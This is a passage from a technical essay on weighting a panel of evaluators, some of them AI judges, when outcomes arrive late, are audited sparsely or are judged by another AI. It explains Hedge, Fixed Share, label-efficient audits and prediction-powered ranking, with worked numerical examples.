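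For a constant delay of 99, D is about 99,000 and the bound is about 479. This is somewhat worse than the 339 for separate copies, but the funder gets one record based on all the outcomes. To get this bound, the funder must lower the learning rate from 0.136 to about 0.01. At the old rate, the bound would exceed 3,000, which guarantees nothing because regret over 1,000 grants cannot exceed 1,000.

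Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2025) report in *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays* that the best achievable regret with full feedback is of order √((T + D)·ln N). They credit this result to Weinberger and Ordentlich and to later work by Joulani and colleagues. Because the bound depends on the delays only through their total, D, a few very slow cases can dominate it. Suppose 950 outcomes each arrive after 10 decisions and 50 each arrive after 500. The bound for Delayed Hedge is then about 284. If the funder ignores the 50 slow cases completely, the bound falls to about 202, which includes the regret of at most 1 that each ignored case adds. Ryabchenko and colleagues describe several methods that choose which cases to skip in this way, but skipping the slow cases leaves the record with nothing about long-term projects.

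Following up a grant also costs money, and Ryabchenko and colleagues ask how many pending cases the funder needs to follow at once. With full feedback and a constant delay, following a fixed number keeps regret at the same order, however long the delay. If delays vary and the funder knows each one when it makes the grant, a number that grows with the logarithm of T is enough. These results assume that the penalties do not depend on the funder's earlier choices.

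*A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) shows how to adapt an algorithm to delays without making copies of it, provided the algorithm performs well when penalized for changing its decisions. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (2026) proves a bound for arbitrary delays that depends on the squared differences between the group's loss and each expert's. A late outcome on which the group and the expert had the same loss therefore adds nothing to the bound.

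### When failures surface before successes

All these bounds assume that each outcome eventually arrives and counts in full. Until then, the outcomes that have arrived may be unrepresentative. For example, a start-up can go bankrupt within a year but may need five years to prove itself, so early outcomes can overrepresent failures.

Suppose a funder makes 100 grants a year and 70 of them succeed. Each failure becomes known after one year and each success after five. One evaluator, the optimist, always recommends funding, and another, the sceptic, always recommends refusal. After five years, the funder knows of 120 failures and no successes. The optimist has a total penalty of 120 and the sceptic has none, so Hedge gives practically all the weight to the sceptic. Their penalties become equal only after eight years, when the funder knows of 210 failures and 210 successes.

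The bias can also go the other way, for instance if a drug relieves symptoms at once but causes side effects years later. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, note that the direction of the bias may differ between options, making the best option look worse than an inferior one.

Forecasting benchmarks have the same problem. A question such as "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can have a known answer today only if the answer is yes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another had resolved early in this way. A model that treats the questions as already resolved can get these right without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible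 answer could have been verified by now.

The funder can do the same by scoring each year's grants together, once five years have passed. After six years it would have one complete set of 100 grants, on which the optimist has a penalty of 30 and the sceptic has 70. This works only if the funder knows how long the slowest outcomes take.

If it doesn't, it can calculate each evaluator's best and worst possible records by assuming that all the missing outcomes went one way, then the other. After five years, 380 outcomes are missing, so the optimist's total penalty could be anything from 120 to 500 and the sceptic's from 0 to 380. The ranges overlap, so the funder should not draw a conclusion yet. In this example, they don't separate until the eighteenth year.

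Lancewicki and colleagues use similarly widened margins for error in an algorithm that drops an option only when it is clearly worse than another. If the delay is unrelated to the outcome's quality, the additional regret is roughly the median delay. Otherwise, it depends on how long it takes for nearly all outcomes to arrive (97.5% of them for a gap of 0.1). They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

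A missing outcome is sometimes informative. *Delay as Payoff in MAB* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies cases where the delay is the payoff, such as the time a reader spends on a web page. If an evaluator recommended a machine for its durability, each month without a breakdown counts in the evaluator's favour, so the funder can credit the evaluator before the machine fails.

### Discounting old penalties

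Delayed outcomes are a bigger problem when the evaluators change in the meantime. Developers replace AI models within months. If a model is used for six months and outcomes take a year, its first score arrives six months after developers retire it.

Even an unchanged model can perform worse when the cases change. *VERA* (Xu, Mohd Razak et al., 2026) tested language-model judges on an auditing task in which humans had verified the correct verdicts. A judge with 8 billion parameters found 85.8% of the critical cases in an earlier test set but only 65.7% in a later one, which had a substantially different proportion of critical cases.

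Hedge adapts slowly to such changes because it never forgets. Suppose evaluator A's average penalty is 0.1 lower than B's for 500 grants, and then B's is 0.1 lower than A's. B needs another 500 grants to draw level. The obvious remedy is to discount old penalties. Before adding each new penalty, the funder multiplies the evaluator's total L by a number γ slightly below 1:

L ← γ·L + penalty, and w = exp(−η·L).

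With γ = 0.99, B draws level after only 69 grants. But the funder's scores are then much less precise, because old outcomes hardly count:

| Discount factor γ | Grants until B draws level | Outcomes behind each score | Smallest gap it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 332 | 1,999 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 199 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 19 | 0.74 |

The third column is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), the number of equally weighted outcomes that would give the same precision in the long run. The last column applies the earlier sample-size formula to ten evaluators at 95% confidence. A funder that wants to detect a gap of 0.1 therefore can't react within 69 grants. If outcomes take 99 further decisions to arrive, B needs 99 more grants in every row, because the discount factor doesn't affect when outcomes arrive.

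Wang, Hang and Singh (2014), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, discuss the same trade-off for software agents that rate each other. Their method keeps discounted counts of each agent's good and bad outcomes and uses them to calculate a success rate and a measure of how certain that rate is. An agent with 100 good outcomes out of 200 has the same success rate as one with 1 out of 2, but its rate is much more certain. At γ = 0.9, a perfect record never counts for more than 10 good outcomes, which gives a certainty of about 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. At γ = 0.99, the limit is 100 outcomes, which gives a certainty of about 0.95. Wang and colleagues criticise the usual practice of setting γ by hand and adjust it automatically to how much each agent's behaviour varies.

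Discounting also weakens the regret guarantee. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2012) gives bounds for discounted regret, in which recent grants count more than old ones. With γ = 0.99, all past grants together count for at most 100 undiscounted grants. For ten evaluators, the bound is about 20, or 0.2 per grant, and it doesn't improve as the funder makes more grants.

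### Fixed Share

Another remedy is to keep every evaluator's share from becoming too small. The Fixed Share algorithm, from Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, takes a small part of the total weight after each round and distributes it among all evaluators. In the version that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues analyse, the funder first computes the usual Hedge shares vᵢ and then sets

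pᵢ = (1 − α)·vᵢ + α/N.

*Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) explains that in the original version, each evaluator passes the fraction α of its share to the others and keeps the rest. A small adjustment to α makes the two versions equivalent.

No share can fall below α/N, so an evaluator that improves can recover quickly. In the example of A and B, with η = 0.49 and α = 0.003, B's share settles at about 3% while A is better. Once B becomes better, it needs about 60 grants to reach half the total weight. With plain Hedge at the same learning rate, B's share would have fallen to about two in a hundred billion, and B would have needed 500 grants to recover.

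Fixed Share has a regret bound relative to the best sequence of evaluators, not just the best single one. If the best evaluator changes three times in 1,000 grants, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' bound is about 122 for ten evaluators, with the values of η and α used above. A funder that knew when the changes would happen could restart Hedge each time, for a bound of 68. Not knowing the dates nearly doubles the bound. Herbster and Warmuth note that their algorithms don't find the dates either, although they do nearly as well as if they had.

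The shares are now an even poorer measure of an evaluator's long-term record, because they mostly reflect recent grants and include the redistributed weight. So the total penalties are still the better record to publish.

Late outcomes complicate Fixed Share because the order of updates matters. Korotin and colleagues store the shares from earlier rounds. When an outcome arrives, they go back to the round it belongs to, apply the penalty there and recompute the shares for every round since. For a constant delay, *Self-Adaptive Learning and Model Predictive Control for Tracking Unknown Dynamics* (2026) uses the simpler method of applying the late result to the current shares.

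The guarantees are very weak when delay and change occur together. For three changes, 1,000 grants and a delay of 99, the bound of Korotin and colleagues is about 1,900, which is more than the largest possible regret. With a delay of only 9, it is still almost 600. If the best evaluator changes every 250 grants, a funder with a delay of 99 relies entirely on outcomes from before the latest change 40% of the time.

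### Specialists

Neither discounting nor Fixed Share deals with evaluators that are sometimes absent. An evaluator that skips a round avoids a penalty that the others receive. Freund, Schapire and colleagues solve this in *Using and combining predictors that specialize* by treating the evaluators as specialists, which are "awake" when they grade a case and "asleep" otherwise. The funder uses only the awake evaluators' shares, rescaled to add up to 1. After the outcome, it updates their weights as usual, then rescales them so that their combined weight is the same as before. The sleeping evaluators keep their weights.

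Suppose A, B and C each hold a third of the weight, but only A and B grade a proposal, with penalties of 0.63 and 0.21. At η = 0.5, and with A and B rescaled to keep their combined two-thirds, their shares become 0.30 and 0.37, and C stays at 0.33. Without the rescaling, C would have the largest share, 0.38, even though it didn't grade the proposal.

If no evaluator graded every case, the funder can't compare the group's total penalty with that of a single best evaluator. The group still does almost as well as each evaluator on the cases that evaluator graded. For an evaluator that graded n cases, the same proof as for Hedge shows that the group's regret on those cases is at most (ln N)/η + η·n/8. For a model that was in service for 250 grants, this bound is about 17 if the funder sets η for that number of cases.

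Freund and colleagues also use specialists to handle changes in which evaluator is best. Their bound is almost as good as Herbster and Warmuth's, but the funder does not need to know the number of decisions or changes in advance. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012) instead combines specialists with Fixed Share. This method sets a forecaster's weight to zero if it will be inactive in the next round and distributes the total weight among the active ones. This suits a model that its developer has permanently withdrawn.

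### When a new version replaces an old one

A retired version can stay asleep, but the funder must still choose a starting weight for its successor. A weight of 1, as at the start of Hedge, would be far too high. After 1,000 grants with a total penalty of 120, an evaluator has a weight of about 0.00000008 at η = 0.136, so a newcomer with a weight of 1 would hold almost all the total weight before grading any proposals. A successor that starts afresh should get the average weight of the other evaluators.

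In the earlier example, the best of ten evaluators had a total penalty of 100, the others had 120 each, and the best held 63% of the weight. Its developer now replaces it with a new version. The new version starts with 63% of the weight if it inherits the old one's weight, and 10% if it starts afresh. The funder could also let it inherit only half of the old version's 20-point lead, which gives it 30%. The table shows how much welfare the group loses over the next 1,000 grants, compared with following the best evaluator throughout. It assumes that outcomes arrive immediately, that the other evaluators keep an average penalty of 0.12, and that luck has no effect.

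| New version's average penalty | Inherits everything | Inherits half the lead | Starts afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, as good as the old version | 3 | 8 | 14 |
| 0.20, much worse | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Inheriting is the better of the two extremes if the funder thinks the new version has at least about a 38% chance of being as good as the old one. Delay changes this calculation because a bad successor keeps its inherited 63% until its first outcome arrives. If that takes 99 more decisions, the loss rises from 7 to about 12.

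Having the new version grade old proposals whose outcomes are already known may not give it a reliable track record, because the model may have seen those outcomes in its training data. Paleka and colleagues warn that developers' published training cutoff dates are unreliable. For example, GPT-4o normally behaved as if it knew nothing after October 2023. But when told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a presidential summit that month, although it might have guessed this from earlier news. Letting the model search the web makes the problem worse, because search engines often return pages with wrong dates even when users restrict the period. Only outcomes from after a model's release are reasonably safe to test on, and a new model doesn't have any yet.

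### Interim scores

While the funder waits for outcomes, it can score evaluators on something it can measure sooner. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes two kinds of substitute for questions that may take decades to resolve. One is a set of early indicators, each closely related to the long-term outcome but not to the other indicators. For a vaccine project, these might be patient recruitment and the first laboratory results.

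The other substitute, reciprocal scoring, needs no outcomes. The organisers randomly divide very accurate forecasters into teams, and each team predicts another team's median forecast. Karger and colleagues argue that, under the right rules, the best strategy is to work out the true answer, because the other team is presumably trying to do so too. The scores are available as soon as both teams have answered. Karger and colleagues therefore suggest "shadowing" every slow question with a reciprocal one, so that forecasters also get quick feedback on questions about the distant future.

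For a panel of AI evaluators, this would be quick and cheap, and Hedge makes the interim penalties easy to correct. Once the true penalty arrives, the funder multiplies the evaluator's weight by exp(−η·(true penalty − interim penalty)), which gives the same result as if the true penalty had been used from the start. Under Fixed Share, the funder would have to recompute the rounds in between.

However, reciprocal scoring cannot reward an evaluator for knowing something that the others don't. Suppose a vaccine will have a welfare of 0.9, but the other team's median forecast is 0.5. An evaluator that answers 0.9 has a squared error of 0.16, while one that mistakenly believes the welfare will be 0.5, and answers 0.5, has an error of zero. An evaluator that knows both numbers will also answer 0.5, so it gets the same score as the mistaken one.

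Karger and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with other forecasters is only a proxy for truth, and that forecasters might collude or coordinate on lazy guesses. They would trust the method only where it has been shown to reduce noise or bias, or to help predict real outcomes. Their method also relies on forecasters who have already proved their accuracy. Earlier sections showed that the errors of AI judges are often strongly correlated, so the funder should use reciprocal scores only after checking, on resolved cases, that they predict real penalties.

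### Retraining instead of reweighting

Verified outcomes can also improve the evaluators. Xu and colleagues periodically retrain a single judge as new batches of verified verdicts arrive, but retraining may erase what the judge learned earlier. In their auditing task, ordinary retraining on four batches made the smaller judge miss more critical cases in both the earlier and the later test set. But it also produced fewer false alarms relative to the cases it found, so its combined score on the later set improved.

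Their method, VERA, uses the judge's internal activations to estimate how likely each judgement is to be correct. For each possible verdict, it compares the average activations behind correct and incorrect judgements, then scores a new judgement by how closely its activations resemble those behind the correct ones. Training then focuses more on correcting mistakes among the judgements that look least reliable, and repeats old examples on which the estimate was most wrong.

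| Judge with 8 billion parameters | Critical cases found, earlier set | Critical cases found, later set |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 85.8% | 65.7% |
| Ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 57.6% |
| VERA | 86.0% | 72.7% |

VERA thus recovered about a third of the decline without doing worse on the earlier cases. The evidence is thin, though. All the percentages that Xu and colleagues report for the later set are consistent with a total of 99 critical cases, so the improvement from 65.7% to 72.7% would be seven cases. The data are also proprietary. On public benchmarks, VERA's advantage over the better of two conventionally trained judges ranged from negligible to 13 percentage points.

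The funder can combine retraining with weighting, but each retrained judge is a new version, so the funder has to decide again how much of the old version's weight to give it. The funder should use each new batch of verdicts to compute penalties before using it to retrain, because a judge that has trained on those verdicts may remember them.

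## When few cases are ever checked

Some outcomes stay unknown unless someone pays to find them out. Suppose the funder receives 10,000 small proposals. It can learn whether a proposal deserves funding only by hiring specialists to examine it in depth, and it can afford 500 of these audits. Each audit gives the right verdict on one case, which determines every evaluator's penalty on that case. How should the funder choose the 500 cases, and how much can it learn from them?

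### Random audits

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, study this problem and credit it to Helmbold and Panizza. Their solution changes only one step of Hedge. After each decision, the funder tosses a biased coin that orders an audit with probability r. If there is an audit, every evaluator's weight changes as follows:

w ← w·exp(−η·penalty/r).

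Each case is audited with probability r. If there is no audit, the weights stay the same. If there is one, the update uses ℓ/r in place of an evaluator's penalty ℓ. As in EXP4, dividing by the probability cancels it out, so the expected penalty is still ℓ.

On average, the logarithm of each weight therefore changes by the same amount as if the funder audited every case. But individual charges vary much more. The charge for a penalty of ℓ has a variance of ℓ²·(1/r − 1). For a penalty of 1, the standard deviation is 1 if the funder audits half of the cases, 4.4 if it audits 5% and 9.9 if it audits 1%.

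It is essential that the funder choose which cases to audit by coin toss. If it audited every twentieth case instead, an opponent who knew the schedule could make a bad evaluator look perfect by letting it fail only on unaudited cases.

The regret proof is similar to the one for EXP4, and gives a bound of (ln N)/η + η·T/(2r). With n expected audits in T rounds, r is n/T, and the best learning rate gives

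regret ≤ T·√(2·ln N/n).

For ten evaluators, 10,000 cases and 500 audits, this bound is about 960. Since no charge can exceed 1/r, we can also use Hoeffding's lemma, as in the original proof for Hedge, to halve the bound to 480. As a check, Hedge has a regret of at most 24 on 500 cases, and each audited case stands for 20 cases, which gives 24 × 20 = 480. With full checking, the bound is 107, as calculated earlier.

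The bound on average regret, 0.048 per case, depends only on the number of audits, so it would be the same if the 500 audits were spread over a million cases. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi compare the number of audits to a sample size, and prove that no method can do much better in general. With two evaluators and 500 audits of 10,000 cases, any method has an expected regret of at least 63 on some sequence of outcomes, while the upper bound for Hedge with random audits is 263.

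These figures are for expected regret, and an unlucky choice of audits can make the actual regret higher. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also give a bound that holds with a chosen probability, but for ten evaluators and a probability of 95% it is about 8,300, which is almost no guarantee.

They also describe a "lazy" version that keeps following the same evaluator until the next audit. It has the same bound on expected regret, provided the outcomes do not depend on the funder's choices. With this version, the funder changes evaluators at most 500 times, which is useful if switching is expensive.

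Auditing before deciding can help. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) studies audits that reveal the best option in time to take it. With 500 audits, its bound is no better than the ones above. But with 2,000 audits, the bound is about 115, compared with 240 if the audits come after the decisions.

### What 500 audits can reveal

By the earlier sample-size formula, 500 random audits are enough to rank the best of ten evaluators first with 95% probability if its average penalty is at least 0.144 lower than each rival's. This is a large gap, equal to 1,440 units of welfare over 10,000 cases.

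As before, smaller gaps become visible if the evaluators usually agree. The table assumes yes-or-no verdicts and uses a normal approximation:

| Cases on which a rival differs from the best evaluator | Such cases among 500 audits | Smallest gap the audits can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 100 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 25 | 0.025 |

Random audits often miss rare, disastrous mistakes. If an evaluator makes ten such mistakes in 10,000 cases, there is a 60% chance that the funder audits none of them.

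### When the audits are not random

Many organisations check a case only if someone complains. Suppose a lenient evaluator wrongly recommends funding 1,500 proposals and wrongly rejects 100, while a strict one wrongly recommends 200 and wrongly rejects 900. The strict evaluator is better, with 1,100 errors to the lenient one's 1,600. The funder refuses a proposal if either evaluator objects, and the two never reject the same good proposal, so it refuses 1,000 good proposals. Half of those applicants complain, which leads to 500 audits. The audits find 50 errors by the lenient evaluator and 450 by the strict one, so Hedge would move its weight to the lenient evaluator, even though it is worse.

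Dividing by the audit probability can't fix this. Nobody complains about receiving money for a bad project, so the audit probability is zero in the cases where the lenient evaluator causes most of its harm.

Checking only disputed cases exaggerates the difference between evaluators' error rates. Suppose two evaluators, A and B, disagree on 1,000 cases, of which A gets 600 right and B gets 400 right. They agree on the other 9,000 and are both wrong on 1,500 of those. If the funder audits a random half of the disputed cases, A appears to be wrong about 40% of the time and B about 60%, although their true error rates across all 10,000 cases are 19% and 21%.

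The audits identify the better evaluator and are sufficient for Hedge. If the funder divides each penalty by one half, A's estimated total is 400 and B's is 600. Both totals leave out the 1,500 shared errors, but omitting the same number from each doesn't change the evaluators' shares of the weight. The funder will therefore have the right weights but won't discover that its panel is often unanimously wrong.

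With more evaluators, the funder must define "disputed" carefully. If it has ten evaluators and audits only votes of 6–4 or closer, an evaluator gets no credit for being the only one to spot a fraud and no penalty for being the only one to miss it.

### Uneven audits with recorded probabilities

The funder can audit some cases more often than others without introducing bias. To do so, it must set the probability of auditing each case before learning the verdict, record that probability, and use it to decide at random whether to audit. It then divides each penalty by the probability recorded for that case, so the expected penalty is again ℓ. The probability can depend on anything the funder already knows, such as the evaluators' grades, the size of the grant or the results of earlier audits.

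Suppose A and B disagree on 2,000 of the 10,000 cases, and both are wrong on 400 of the 8,000 on which they agree. The funder could audit every case with a probability of 5%, or it could audit disputed cases with a probability of 20% and the rest with a probability of 1.25%. Both plans lead to about 500 audits:

| | Even audits | Uneven audits |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed cases audited | 100 | 400 |
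| Other cases audited | 400 | 100 |
| Standard error of the difference between A's and B's errors | 195 | 89 |
| Standard error of the number of shared errors | 87 | 178 |

The uneven plan is much better for comparing the two evaluators, but worse for finding out how often both are wrong. When the funder finds a shared error under this plan, it penalizes each evaluator by 80, so again their shares don't change.

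When every case is equally likely to be audited, dividing each penalty by the audit probability r is equivalent to using a higher learning rate, so a funder that forgets to divide still gets the right ranking. If the probabilities vary, forgetting to divide can make the ranking wrong.

The funder can also vary the total number of audits. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) analyses a method for yes-or-no questions that sets the probability of each audit from the evaluators' weighted votes. The method aims to keep regret of the same order as if the funder checked every case. If the best evaluator leads by Δ, this takes roughly √T/Δ² audits for T cases. Ignoring constants, a lead of 0.1 means 100,000 audits for a million cases, but 10,000 audits for 10,000 cases, which saves nothing. In the worst case, the method must check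 a fixed fraction of all cases. In simulations with 225 evaluators and 50,000 cases, it audited far fewer cases than full checking, with only slightly higher regret.

### Combining audits with AI verdicts

The funder can also use audits to estimate how good the outcomes are overall. Prediction-powered inference can make this estimate more precise by also using the AI verdicts on unaudited cases. For each case, the funder takes the AI verdict f and, if it audited the case, adds the correction (y − f)/r, where y is the audited verdict. The average over all cases is unbiased however bad the AI verdicts are, because the expected correction is y − f.

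Suppose an AI system judges 90% of the grants successful, but the true figure is 80%. The AI is wrong on 12% of cases, mostly because it is too generous. With 500 random audits alone, the standard error of the estimated success rate would be 1.8 percentage points. With the AI verdicts and the correction, it would be 1.5 points, as if the funder had made about 700 audits. (Without the correction, the estimate would simply be wrong by ten points.)

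*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to leaderboards that rank language models by human votes. These votes are so scarce that in October 2026, the top model on the mathematics leaderboard of Arena, a website where people compare models, could have had any true rank from 1 to 29. Leaderboards also often collect more votes on some pairs of models than on others, just as an uneven audit checks some cases more often than others.

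The experiment used real prompts, answers from ten language models and scores from ten AI judges, but a separate model simulated the human votes. Each trial had 10,000 simulated votes and 30,000 prompts with AI judgements only. In 10% of rounds, the program compared a random pair of models. In the rest, it chose a pair from the five models that were leading at the time. Sargent and colleagues then calculated 90% confidence intervals for the differences between all pairs of models, and checked how often each interval contained the true value:

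| Method | Coverage of the worst interval |
|---|---|
| Human votes, not divided by probability | 40% |
| Human votes, divided by probability | 88% |
| AI judgements alone | 0% |
| Prediction-powered, not divided by probability | 0% |
| Prediction-powered, divided by probability (PP-Rank) | 88% |

PP-Rank, their own method, had a mean squared error 36% lower than that of human votes divided by probability. A second experiment chose pairs to identify the best model. PP-Rank identified it with statistical confidence in 74% of trials, compared with 52% for human votes alone.

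Good AI judges can reduce the need for human votes but not eliminate it. Sargent and colleagues prove that if human preferences are noisy and the probability of comparing some pair approaches zero, no well-behaved estimator of that pair's win rate can reach the usual precision. In a simulation with four models, PP-Rank cut the cost of comparisons by 53% with a perfect judge but only 14% with a mediocre one.

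PP-Rank learns how much to rely on the AI judge, but it ranks the models once, at a time fixed in advance. It doesn't keep a running weight for each evaluator.

### Looking at the results before the audits are finished

A funder that pays for each audit will want to stop auditing as soon as the answer is clear. Ordinary confidence intervals don't allow this, because checking them after every audit gives the funder many chances to be misled. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) constructs intervals that stay valid even when checked after every audit.

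For each possible value of the average human verdict, the method, called AAELI, tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets against that value. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the initial stake. AAELI rules out a value once its gambler reaches that level. The true value therefore has at least a 95% chance of never being ruled out, however often the funder looks at the results and whenever it stops.

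AAELI also learns which cases to audit. It starts by auditing all cases with equal probability, then uses the results to estimate how uncertain the human verdict is for each new case. The audit probability is proportional to the standard deviation of that verdict, with a fixed minimum so that every case has some chance of being audited. In a simulation with three AI judges and 10,000 cases, AAELI needed 620 audits on average to reach an interval 0.1 wide, while four other methods needed between 734 and 1,121. On real human votes from Chatbot Arena, it needed about 870, and the best alternative needed 1,100.

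Surprisingly, auditing the cases on which the AI judges disagreed was markedly worse than auditing evenly. Uneven audits had an advantage in the example of A and B, but the goal there was different. Gao and colleagues estimate an average human verdict, which can be very uncertain even when all the judges agree. Cases on which two evaluators agree don't help the funder learn which one is better.

The same principle covers both goals. To compare A and B, the funder could replace the human verdict with (1 + A's penalty − B's penalty)/2, which also lies between 0 and 1. When the two evaluators agree, this number is always one half and its standard deviation is zero, so nearly all the audits should go to cases where they disagree. The funder would then have an interval for the gap between A and B that it could consult at any time.

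AAELI updates its estimate after each audit, but it keeps no evaluator weights. Its guarantee also assumes that the cases are independent draws from a stable source, which Hedge does not require.

### Updating weights with a label budget

*Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (Ghari, Peters and colleagues, 2026) uses audits to update multiplicative weights over time. The system has a small, specially trained judge and a more expensive, large general-purpose one. It keeps one weight for the small judge alone and another for a blend of both judges' ratings. The more weight the blend has, the more often the system consults the large judge. For each case, it also asks a human for a rating with probability s, the label budget divided by the number of cases.

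The system divides the small judge's loss by s, as in label-efficient prediction. It can compute the blend's loss only if it also consulted the large judge, which happens with probability ψ, so it divides that loss by s·ψ. If s is 0.1 and ψ is 0.5, it multiplies the blend's observed loss by 20. If a funder's audits revealed only the outcome of the chosen option, the funder could likewise divide the observed loss by both the audit probability and the probability of choosing that option.

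The system also adjusts the proportions of the blend after each human rating. Ghari and colleagues prove that its regret relative to the best fixed blend grows no faster than T^(2/3), where T is the number of cases. This bound grows more slowly than T but faster than the √T bound for Hedge with full feedback.

In a test on about 1,000 AI-generated images, the system sent 10% of them to humans for rating. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.336 with human ratings, compared with 0.315 for the small judge alone. However, the large judge rated every image in this test, so little depended on the multiplicative weights. The gain probably came from adjusting the blend.

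Ghari and colleagues also varied the label budget on two text tasks, running each setting 1,000 times. More human ratings increased the average correlation only slightly but made the results much more consistent between runs. The variance formula predicts this, because a lower audit rate makes the charges noisier without changing their average. Someone who runs the system only once therefore has reason to consider the spread as well as the average.

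### Giving up unbiasedness

With very few audits, an unbiased estimate can be so noisy that a slightly biased one is better. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to estimate how closely an AI judge's scores track human ones. The method has other AI models score every case and draws 20 random subsets of the cases. It then picks the subset on which the judge's average correlation with the other models is closest to its average correlation with them on the full set, and humans rate only that subset.

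For example, suppose the judge's correlation with the other models is 0.70 overall, 0.55 on one subset and 0.69 on another. The second subset looks more typical, so the humans should rate that one. Across 15 datasets and four measures of agreement, Metric Match's average error was 18.7% lower than that of random selection, and it needed 32.5% fewer human ratings for the same accuracy. It was more accurate than random selection in about 84% of comparisons. The advantage was smaller, at 65%, when the task was only to decide whether a judge was reliable enough to use.

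The method assumes that a subset that is typical for the AI models is also typical for humans. If all the models overlook the same kind of fraud, a subset with no such frauds may look typical, and the judge will seem more reliable than it is. Random audits would, on average, include these frauds in proportion to how often they occur.

Metric Match estimates a judge's reliability once and doesn't update any weights. It could help a funder decide which evaluators to admit to its panel, but the ratings it collects are not a good basis for Hedge, because the funder would have to work out afterwards how likely each case was to be selected. That probability depends on how the AI models scored all the cases.

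## When the reference verdict comes from an AI

Audits are expensive, so many organisations let an AI system supply the reference verdicts. For example, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tests AI judges on 54 directories of code. Human experts scored 15 of these, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat AI judges' verdicts as the truth or adjust them using rules of thumb, such as combining the answers to several prompts.

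Suppose the funder does the same and, after each decision, asks a large AI model, which we call the reference, whether the project deserved the money. Hedge then penalises every evaluator that disagreed with the reference. Whether the best evaluator still ends up with the most weight depends on how the reference errs.

### Independent errors

Take yes-or-no verdicts, and suppose an evaluator is wrong on a fraction e of cases and the reference on a fraction ε. The two disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability

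e·(1 − ε) + (1 − e)·ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)·e.

With a reference that errs 20% of the time, an evaluator with a true error rate of 10% has an observed rate of 26%, and one with a true rate of 15% has an observed rate of 29%. The better evaluator still has the lower penalty, but by three percentage points instead of five. In general, a reference with error rate ε multiplies the gap between two evaluators by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.5 the reference is no better than a coin flip, and above that the ranking reverses.

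Since the number of outcomes needed to rank the evaluators grows with the inverse square of the gap, it rises by the factor 1/(1 − 2ε)². For ten evaluators, a true gap of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the earlier formula gives:

| Error rate of the reference | Observed gap | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 1,039 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 1,623 |
| 20% | 0.06 | 2,885 |
| 30% | 0.04 | 6,492 |
| 40% | 0.02 | 25,965 |

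At a 20% error rate, the funder needs about 2.8 times as many verdicts, which is often worthwhile because AI verdicts are cheap. The regret bound grows by a smaller factor. Hedge keeps the observed regret below 34 over 1,000 grants, and the expected true regret is the expected observed regret divided by 0.6, so it stays below about 57.

Hedge doesn't need a value for ε. The term ε adds the same amount to every evaluator's expected penalty, so it cancels, and the factor 1 − 2ε acts like a lower learning rate. But the funder needs ε to work out how good an evaluator is. An observed error rate of 26% means a true rate of 10% if the reference is wrong 20% of the time, but about 16% if it is wrong 15% of the time.

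Independence can fail simply because the reference is lenient. Suppose half of the projects are good, and the reference approves all of those but also 40% of the bad ones, so it errs on 20% of all cases. A lenient evaluator rejects 2% of the good projects and approves 30% of the bad ones, while a strict one rejects 20% of the good and approves 2% of the bad. The strict evaluator is better, with a true error rate of 11% against 16%. But measured against the reference, its error rate is 30% and the lenient evaluator's is 24%, even if all errors on bad projects are independent. This happens because the reference marks some wrong approvals as correct and some correct rejections as errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* therefore describes a judge by its rates of true and false positives, and allows them to vary between groups of cases.

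In one respect, the AI's errors matter less with graded welfare than with yes-or-no verdicts. The welfare-based penalty is linear in welfare, so if the AI's welfare estimates are right on average whatever the evaluators recommended, the penalties are right on average too, and the gaps between them don't shrink. Errors in yes-or-no verdicts can't average out this way, because a wrong verdict on a good project is always too low. If the AI overrates every option by the same amount, the shares don't change either.

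A bias towards one kind of option can change how the evaluators rank. In the example with the battery, the vaccine and the seed, evaluator B has a penalty of 0.21 and C, which favours the seed, has 0.42. If the AI rates the seed's welfare above 0.8 instead of the true 0.5, C's penalty falls below B's.

### Shared errors

When an evaluator and the reference make the same mistake on a yes-or-no question, they agree, and the evaluator receives no penalty. If s is the fraction of cases on which both are wrong, they disagree on a fraction

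e + ε − 2s.

Suppose again that the reference errs on 20% of cases. Evaluator X errs on 10%, independently of the reference, so s is 2% and the two disagree on 26% of cases. Evaluator Y errs on 15%, and the reference also errs on all of those cases, so s is 15% and the two disagree on only 5%. Y is less accurate than X but looks far better when scored against the reference, and collecting more AI verdicts only makes the funder more confident in the wrong ranking.

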